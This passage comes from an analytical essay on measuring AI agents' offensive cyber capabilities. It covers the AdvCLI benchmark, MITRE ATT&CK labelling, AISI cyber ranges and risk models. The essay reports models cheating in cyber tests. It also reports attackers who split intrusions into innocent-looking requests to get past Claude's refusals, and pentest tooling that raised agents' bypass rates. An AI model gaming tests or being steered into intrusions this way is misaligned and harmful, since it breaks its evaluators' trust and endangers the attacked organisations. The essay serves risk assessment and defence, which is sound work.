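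Of the entry's 26 techniques, 16 fall under Reconnaissance, Resource Development or Discovery, which AdvCLI doesn't cover. Finding out what was on the network was a large part of what the group used Claude for in this campaign. An agent in AdvCLI may have to do this to finish another task, but it gets no separate credit for it.

### What the labels record and leave out

Despite these problems, ATT&CK makes the comparison possible. Anthropic's investigators and AdvCLI's designers worked separately on different material, but their results can be compared well enough to show where the benchmark has too many tasks and where it has none. The catalogue of 482 observed techniques also shows how narrow a 140-task benchmark is. Because the entries come mainly from real incidents, a designer who uses them is less likely to spend months on an attack that nobody carries out.

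The labels also connect a result to known defences. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that version 18 of ATT&CK added Detection Strategies, which are general approaches to spotting a technique, and Analytics, which give the detection logic for a particular platform. MITRE lists 703 Detection Strategies and 1,770 Analytics for the Enterprise Matrix in version 20. If an agent completes a task, a security team can look up the technique and check whether they collect the data needed to detect it.

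The labels leave out the order of the steps and how they depend on one another. MITRE's page on the November 2025 campaign lists the techniques alphabetically, so Account Discovery, which happened inside the victims' networks, comes before the scanning that preceded the break-in. The page also has separate entries for finding credentials in files and using stolen credentials to log in. Logging in this way depends on something like the credential search, but a reader has to work that out from the descriptions. Beard (2025) reports in *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update* that MITRE redesigned its detection guidance partly to help users connect behaviours into a possible chain. The new guidance may help a defender recognise a sequence, but it doesn't record the sequence that a particular agent followed.

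ATT&CK labels also don't record speed, so an attack that takes a human specialist a month can get the same labels as one carried out much faster with AI. In January 2026, an intruder used Claude during an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, part of a wider campaign described in SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude mapped the internal network and identified one server as a route to the industrial equipment. Dragos, an industrial security company that investigated the case, concluded that the techniques were mostly well documented and that the attack stood out for how quickly the AI used them, according to Smart Water Magazine. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had interpreted the unfamiliar network without any prior context about industrial systems.

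The labels don't show an attack's novelty or its difficulty. Using an exploit that anybody can download gets the same technique label as using one the attacker wrote for a single target, as GTG-1002 did with Claude's help.

Guru and colleagues think ATT&CK's most important omission is how an agent directs the whole operation. All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category, but there was no entry for an AI that links the stages of an attack, changes course when something fails or acts without human intervention. They ask MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques, and say they are discussing possible changes to ATT&CK with MITRE.

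A benchmark doesn't have to wait for new labels. It can record the missing information beside the existing ones:

| Missing from the label | What the benchmark can record |
|---|---|
| Order and dependence | Which earlier result each step used |
| Speed and scale | Time from request to confirmed effect; number of machines attacked at once |
| Difficulty | Starting rights, help supplied and the success rate of human testers |
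| Novelty | Whether a working solution was public before the run |
| Direction | Human messages after the first request; who chose the targets; changes of plan that nobody suggested |

AdvCLI already tests one part of direction, because the agent works alone after a single request. But the request sets the goal and often much of the method, so the agent has few strategic decisions to make.

AdvCLI presents a whole attack chain in one request, and agents started only 40 per cent of these chains. GTG-1002 gave Claude small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. To test whether this difference affects refusals, a designer could run the same 26 chains once as single requests and once as series of separate requests, with the same final check. If agents completed many more chains when the requests were separate, the published bypass rate would understate the risk from an organised attacker.

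Luo and colleagues found some evidence that the software around a model matters. They gave Cursor IDE, running Claude Sonnet 4, a package of professional penetration-testing tools and repeated the attack chains. On the first attempt, the bypass rate rose by 80.77 percentage points (21 of the 26 chains) and the success rate by 53.85 (14 chains). A rise of 21 means the agent started at most five chains without the tools. So besides making the agent more capable, the package made it far more likely to start a chain, perhaps because professional security tools made the requests look legitimate.

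### What version 20 added

ATT&CK covered some uses of AI before version 20. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a data file for version 19, covers the November 2025 campaign. The techniques it lists include obtaining access to an AI system and generating content, here Claude's running documentation of the attack. These two entries describe resources the attacker acquired or produced. According to the campaign's description, Claude did most of the work with little human involvement, but none of the listed techniques represents that.

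Version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, added techniques that target or use AI, and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The entry probably covers the wider campaign that included the Monterrey attack. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's independent copy of the new matrix, lists Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new techniques under Execution, and Anti-Automation Evasion as a new technique under Stealth.

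The two prompt-injection entries will help designers of benchmarks that test whether outsiders can hijack an agent. Designers could already use ATT&CK to label what a hijacked agent did, but it had no specific label for the hijacking. They can now label the hijacking as Indirect Prompt Injection and the result as, for example, Credential Access. The entries are less useful for AdvCLI, because its tests don't involve hijacking.

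None of these three techniques describes an agent that directs an intrusion. Version 20 keeps the same 15 tactics and the same kinds of entry as version 19, and it doesn't add the cross-cutting category that Anthropic wanted. A new technique might cover part of what an autonomous agent does, but a single technique under one tactic is poorly suited to describing behaviour that links several tactics. Version 20 therefore covers attacks on AI systems better than version 19 did, but it probably still doesn't adequately cover attacks that an AI runs.

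El lado del mal, a Spanish security blog, argues that MITRE should develop ATLAS for this purpose, since it is MITRE's existing catalogue for AI. But MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes ATLAS as covering attacks that target AI-enabled systems. An agent that breaks into an ordinary company network is the attacker's tool rather than its target, so ATLAS's scope would have to change considerably.

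One could also reply that nothing needs to change, because a catalogue of behaviours doesn't have to describe everything a test measures. Victims may be unable to tell whether a person or a model chose the next step, since they see the same login either way. A label for this distinction would then be of little use to defenders, because few of them could apply it.

This reply is right that AdvCLI's designers could measure time, independence and changes of plan without MITRE's involvement, but it is less convincing as an argument against new ATT&CK entries. ATT&CK already includes behaviour that victims can't see, such as buying servers before an attack. The main benefit of a shared catalogue is that people can compare benchmark results with incident reports, and they won't be able to do that if every company and research team defines autonomy in its own way.

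### Scoring the noise

AdvCLI's verifier doesn't check whether anyone would have noticed the attack. An agent may complete a task by trying thousands of passwords, which most monitored companies would detect. Luo and colleagues argue that existing detection methods often miss attacks by agents because many of the steps use ordinary utilities and look harmless on their own. That may be true, but AdvCLI can't test the claim because its network has no endpoint detection products.

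MITRE runs a separate programme, ATT&CK Evaluations, that tests detection. Its team imitates the known behaviour of a real intruder group, step by step, on machines protected by a vendor's product. MITRE then reports whether the product detected each step and how much detail it gave, from raw data to an alert that identifies the technique. It does not rank the products. Recent rounds have also included harmless activity to test for false alarms.

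ATT&CK Evaluations and AdvCLI therefore test the same kinds of technique from opposite sides. In the evaluations, the attack follows a plan and the products vary. In AdvCLI, the agents vary and there is no product. A combined test would run each agent against a network with a working product and compare the times of the alerts with the time of the harmful effect. It could then report an undetected success rate:

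undetected success rate = successes with no alert before the effect ÷ all tasks

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks (the numbers are invented):

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 30 |
| Successes with an earlier alert | 40 | 12 |
| Undetected successes | 10 | 18 |

Agent A has the higher attack success rate, but Agent B is the greater danger to a company that responds to its alerts.

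An alert helps only if somebody can act on it in time, so the designer should publish the time between the first alert and the harmful effect. A company can then compare that interval with its own response time. Mamun and colleagues' successful agents finished their simpler scenario in 17 to 33 minutes, so a security team that needed an hour to respond would have been too late even if the first action had raised an alarm. Tasks with a dormant program need separate treatment. AdvCLI sends the Port Knocking signal as soon as the agent has finished, whereas a real intruder might wait weeks, giving defenders much longer to find the program.

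Detection also changes the value of repeated attempts. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding without an alert, a 25 per cent chance of succeeding with one, a 30 per cent chance of failing without one and a 25 per cent chance of failing with one. If nobody is watching, its chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.45)⁵ = 0.95

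If the first alert ends the attack, only an undetected success counts, and the agent can try again only after an undetected failure:

0.20 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.30² + 0.30³ + 0.30⁴) = 0.29

The same agent would score 95 per cent in an unmonitored sandbox and 29 per cent on a network where every alert gets an immediate response. Most company networks are somewhere between the two.

Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, argues that AI attacks should be detected by behaviour and not only by traditional indicators. A product that looks for unusual behaviour could catch more agents, but it could also flag administrators doing their jobs. To provide a baseline, the designer should run legitimate administrative tasks on the same network and publish the number of alerts they cause. If a product raises as many alerts during ordinary work as during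 an attack, those alerts are little evidence that a defender would have recognised the attack.

The product should first run in a mode that records alerts without blocking anything, so the designer can see how far the agent gets. A second set of runs with blocking on would show whether the agent gives up, finds another route or tries to disable the product. More than half of the accounts in Anthropic's study sought help with impairing defences, so a benchmark of AI misuse should include that test.

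## Judging what the scores say about a whole intrusion

An intruder who wants a company's research files may have to gain higher permissions, find a password, move to another machine and copy the files out. AdvCLI's tactic scores give a success rate for each kind of step, but not the chance that an agent will complete all of them in one attack. That chance depends on how the steps affect one another and on what the agent does when one fails.

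### From steps to a chain

The simplest estimate multiplies the rates. If an attack has six independent steps, and the agent gets one try at each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it completes the attack about a quarter of the time:

0.8⁶ = 0.26

With 32 steps at the same rate, it would complete fewer than one attack in 1,000.

Real steps are rarely independent. Suppose the agent completes every step on four networks in five and fails every step on the rest. It scores 80 per cent on each step and also completes 80 per cent of whole attacks, because its failures all fall on the same networks. If the failures were instead spread across different runs, every run could include at least one failed step, and the agent would complete no attacks. Six step scores of 80 per cent are therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0 to 80 per cent.

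A step can also be harder or easier in a chain than on its own. A separate Lateral Movement task may supply a login for the next machine, whereas in a chain the agent has to find the login and work out what it gives access to. But an agent that gains administrator rights early will find many later steps easier.

Recovery from errors raises the estimate a great deal. If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 96 per cent of the time and the six-step attack succeeds 78 per cent of the time (0.96⁶). The agent has to notice a failure before it can retry, so Mamun and colleagues recorded how often their agents retried a step and how often they moved on too early.

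Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If two independent routes each have a 26 per cent chance of working, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one works. Some steps are also optional. In the simpler of Mamun and colleagues' two scenarios, the last two of the nine steps clean up after the agent has read the protected file. If the agent had an 80 per cent chance of completing each step, it would complete all nine 13 per cent of the time but read the file 21 per cent of the time.

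Agents look for routes that the designer didn't plan. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that five models took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of cyber test runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some unplanned routes would work on a real network, while others exist only because of the test's design. The designer has to read the runs to tell them apart.

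### One model in two frameworks

DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in AdvCLI show that a model's score on separate tasks can be a poor guide to how it performs on chains. The counts follow from the percentages Luo and colleagues publish.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro | In ReAct | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Technique-guided tasks started | 52 of 74 | 63 of 74 |
| Technique-guided tasks completed | 38 (51.35%) | 46 (62.16%) |
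| Completed once started | 73% | 73% |
| Attack chains started | 4 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Attack chains completed | 1 (3.85%) | 15 (57.69%) |
| Completed once started | 25% | 65% |

On the guided tasks, the model was equally likely in both frameworks to finish a task it started, and it scored higher in OpenClaw because it started more of them. On the chains, it started 19 more in OpenClaw and completed 14 more. If we again hold each factor at its average, starting more chains accounts for about nine of the 14 extra completions, and finishing a larger share of those it started accounts for about five.

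The evidence for a difference in skill is weak, because ReAct's 25 per cent comes from only four chains. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 70 per cent, and the interval for OpenClaw's 65 per cent runs from 45 to 81. The evidence that the model rarely starts a chain in ReAct is much stronger, since it started only four of the 26 and completed one, even with five attempts at each. A company that saw only the one completed chain in 26 might think the model couldn't carry out long attacks, when it never started 22 of them.

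OpenClaw is not better for chains with every model. GPT-4o started about the same number in each framework, 16 in ReAct and 17 in OpenClaw, but completed six in ReAct and only two in OpenClaw. In ReAct, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro both succeeded on 51.35 per cent of guided tasks, but GPT-4o completed six chains and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed one.

The chains also provide a rough test of multiplying the success rates of individual steps. Each chain has at least two steps, because the agent must gain higher permissions and then move to another machine. If each step succeeded 73 per cent of the time, the agent would complete 53 per cent of two-step chains and fewer of the longer ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 65 per cent of the chains it started in OpenClaw. The interval around that figure includes 53 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance. The agent could also have recovered from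 errors, or the steps could have been easier than the separate tasks.

### The longer ranges

AdvCLI's chains are short compared with the attacks in a cyber range, a simulated network built for long intrusions. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from studying a company network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected database and groups the steps into nine milestones. When a run grows too long for the model to read in full, the software condenses the earlier part, and the agent also has to work from that shortened record.

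AISI has since built harder ranges. The table gives the main results.

| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
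| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview's results varied widely. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The steps Opus 4.6 didn't complete may have been harder than the ones it did, so an average of 16 doesn't mean it was halfway to taking over the network.

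With only ten runs, the interval for 3 successes is 11 to 60 per cent and the interval for 6 is 31 to 83 per cent, so the later version's gain on this cyber range alone could be luck. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's first result as 2 in 10, which is hardly different from the later figure of 3 in 10. The evidence that the later Mythos Preview had improved is stronger because it also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial equipment range that no model had completed before.

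Cooling Tower also shows how failing an early step can leave a later skill untested. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the range that was an ordinary office network, so it never got far enough to attack the industrial systems. AISI therefore warns that the model's failure doesn't necessarily show weakness against those systems.

Success on long, narrow tasks didn't guarantee success on a range. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. It also solved the sixth once AISI lifted the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. But it completed The Last Ones in only three of ten runs, even though that range had a larger token budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did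 about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Refusals probably don't explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's result, because AISI saw few of them when testing the model. The model may have lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long operation, but AISI says its results can't distinguish between the two.

A larger budget might have taken some of these models further. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

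AISI's main caveat in April was that The Last Ones had no security team, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. The agent also began with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy was a partial answer. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps built it as a hardened company network, with automated protection on the machines and no deliberately planted route through it. The agent had to obtain a form of the administrator's password for the research section. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*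 (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run that finished. An unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

This is strong evidence that a model can, on its own, get through a network with good basic security. Even with only 12 runs, the interval for GPT-6.2 Astra starts at 76 per cent, but it applies only to this network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public versions would do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats: nobody was responding to alerts, one Windows credential protection was off, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

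A fault in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no logins, but AISI says they in effect started inside the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence of what the models can do once inside than of whether they can get in.

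The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, called the result a significant step up. It also said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Another test supports that caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group.

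### From capability to risk

Even a perfect score on a realistic range wouldn't show how often criminals will use the agent or how much damage they will do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that many researchers treat success on a benchmark as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard, then estimating how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

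Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends, according to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, on whether it cuts costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise and helps them evade defences. To assess the consequences, Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask who would use the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

Their main example is phishing. Language models wrote convincing phishing emails early on, and many people expected a surge in attacks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry group saw attacks rise until March 2023 and then fall suddenly, and it attributed the fall to the closure of a service offering free domain names. If that is right, writing the emails was not what limited phishing, and a benchmark of persuasive emails measured the wrong thing. But a count of attacks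 can't show whether each one became more likely to fool somebody.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also gave chatbots 100 technical requests of the kind an attacker might make. The models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. The researchers judged the risk moderate because such help would give attackers only a limited advantage and limited scope for harm.

Evidence from agents looks different on most of these questions. Almost any criminal could afford a successful run on Zero Energy, which costs $168. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case that bears on both reach and expertise. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in about a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. GTG-1002's campaign against about 30 organisations suggests that capable groups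 also find agents worth using. How well agents evade defenders remains uncertain, because neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team.

So the finding of moderate risk from chatbots shouldn't be applied to agents. The argument about method is stronger. Most of the evidence that attackers have adopted agents comes from investigations of real misuse, and no benchmark could have supplied it. But that evidence arrives only after somebody has been attacked. Tests on a range can give earlier warning, so it is worth continuing to test capabilities even though the tests measure only part of the risk.

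### A small risk model

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose combining the different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events with arrows showing which events affect which others. Each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that affect it. Benchmarks, tests by human attackers and other evaluations help supply these probabilities, and the estimate changes as new evidence comes in. Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, but it also works for an intrusion.

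In the invented example below, a company's security affects whether an attacker gets in, whether the agent completes the attack and whether anybody stops it. Only the 60 per cent figure comes from a test; it is the later Mythos Preview's result on The Last Ones.

| Event | Weak network | Hardened network | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker picks such a company | 60% | 40% | Incident records |
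| The attacker gets in | 30% | 10% | Incident records and experts |
| The agent could complete the attack from there | 60% | 10% | Cyber ranges |
| Nobody stops it in time | 80% | 30% | Defence exercises and experts |

The chance that an attempted intrusion succeeds is:

0.6 × (0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80) + 0.4 × (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.088

At that rate, 1,000 attempts a year would lead to about 88 successful intrusions. Multiplying the 88 intrusions by the average loss from each gives an estimate of yearly damage, which a government or an AI company could compare with a limit it had set in advance.

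Multiplying the average probabilities of the three events would give 5.3 per cent (0.22 × 0.40 × 0.60). That is too low, because a company that is easy to enter also tends to be easy to move through and slow to respond. The network accounts for this by making all three events depend on the state of the company's security.

The estimate in the example also depends heavily on numbers that don't come from a range. Suppose a new model raised the agent's success on hardened networks from 10 to 90 per cent. The overall estimate would rise only from 8.8 to 9.7 per cent, because few attackers get into those companies and defenders stop most of those who do. If experts instead halved the 80 per cent in the last row, the estimate would fall from 8.8 to 4.4 per cent. The range result is uncertain too. A result of 6 out of 10 is consistent with anything from 31 to 83 per cent, so the estimate could be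 anywhere from about 4.6 to 12.1 per cent, even if every other number were exact.

Someone also has to decide which events to include, which arrows to draw, and whether The Last Ones is enough like a weak company network for its result to go in the table. A wrong choice can do more harm than a wrong probability. For instance, the example has no arrow from the agent's skill to its chance of getting in, so it would understate the risk from a model that is good at Initial Access.

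The defenders' row will also change, because defenders use AI. When Kassianik and colleagues tested models on questions about past security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 per cent of the points. That score probably overstates the model's ability, because the questions are public and some models could answer many of them without looking at the evidence. Investigating an old incident is also easier than stopping a live one. An expert would have to judge how far such a result should lower the 80 per cent.

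Researchers can test part of the model against incident records. In this example, the model predicts that about 99 per cent of successful attacks hit weak networks. If investigators found that a fifth of real victims had hardened networks, at least one of the model's numbers or arrows would be wrong.

### Alone, with a novice or with an expert

AdvCLI and the AISI ranges test an agent working alone. A company deciding whether to release a model may also need to know how much the model adds to what a person could already do. Researchers call this uplift:

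uplift = result with the model − result without it

An agent that scores well alone can add little for an expert who would have succeeded anyway, and an agent that fails alone can still help a great deal if a person can get it past the one step where it gets stuck. AISI acknowledges that a person steering the agent might have improved the Zero Energy results, but it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

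| Question | Study design | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do alone? | Give it a goal on a cyber range and no further help | Share of attacks completed, and their cost |
| What does it add to a novice? | Assign novices at random to work with the agent or with ordinary resources such as a search engine | Difference in the share who succeed |
| What does it add to an expert? | Have experts attack matched networks, with the agent on some and without it on others, in random order | Difference in time, number of targets or difficulty of targets |
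| What does an expert add to the agent? | Run the agent with and without an expert's plan | Difference in steps completed |

Mamun and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without an expert's plan belongs in the last row. The plans helped, so expertise was still valuable to those agents. The study didn't test human attackers working without an agent, so it can't show how much the agents would help an expert.

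The novice study needs random assignment, because people who choose to use an agent may be more skilled or determined than those who don't. If 5 per cent of novices succeed without the agent and 20 per cent with it, researchers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A smaller trial could easily miss this fourfold increase, so the lack of a significant effect in the earlier RAND study doesn't prove that the model gave no help.

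An autonomous result suggests what a novice might achieve, because if an agent can complete an attack from a single request, the person making the request needs little skill for that part. But the AISI runs started with network access, a working set-up built by specialists, and models without their usual safeguards. A novice would have to obtain all three. A trial of a released product should leave its safeguards on.

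The share of attacks that succeed may be the wrong measure of how much an agent helps experts. An expert might take 20 hours to break into a network and succeed nine times in ten. If an agent cut this to two hours, the expert could attempt ten times as many attacks in the same time, even if the success rate stayed the same. A study that gave every expert a week on one network and measured only the success rate would find no uplift.

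The distinction matters for the limits that AI companies set themselves, several of which Jackson and colleagues list. One of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds concerns a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal, and Zero Energy is directly relevant to it. Amazon's threshold concerns a model that would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge, to find valuable new weaknesses and automate attacks on them. Testing that properly requires people of that skill, some working with the model and some without it.
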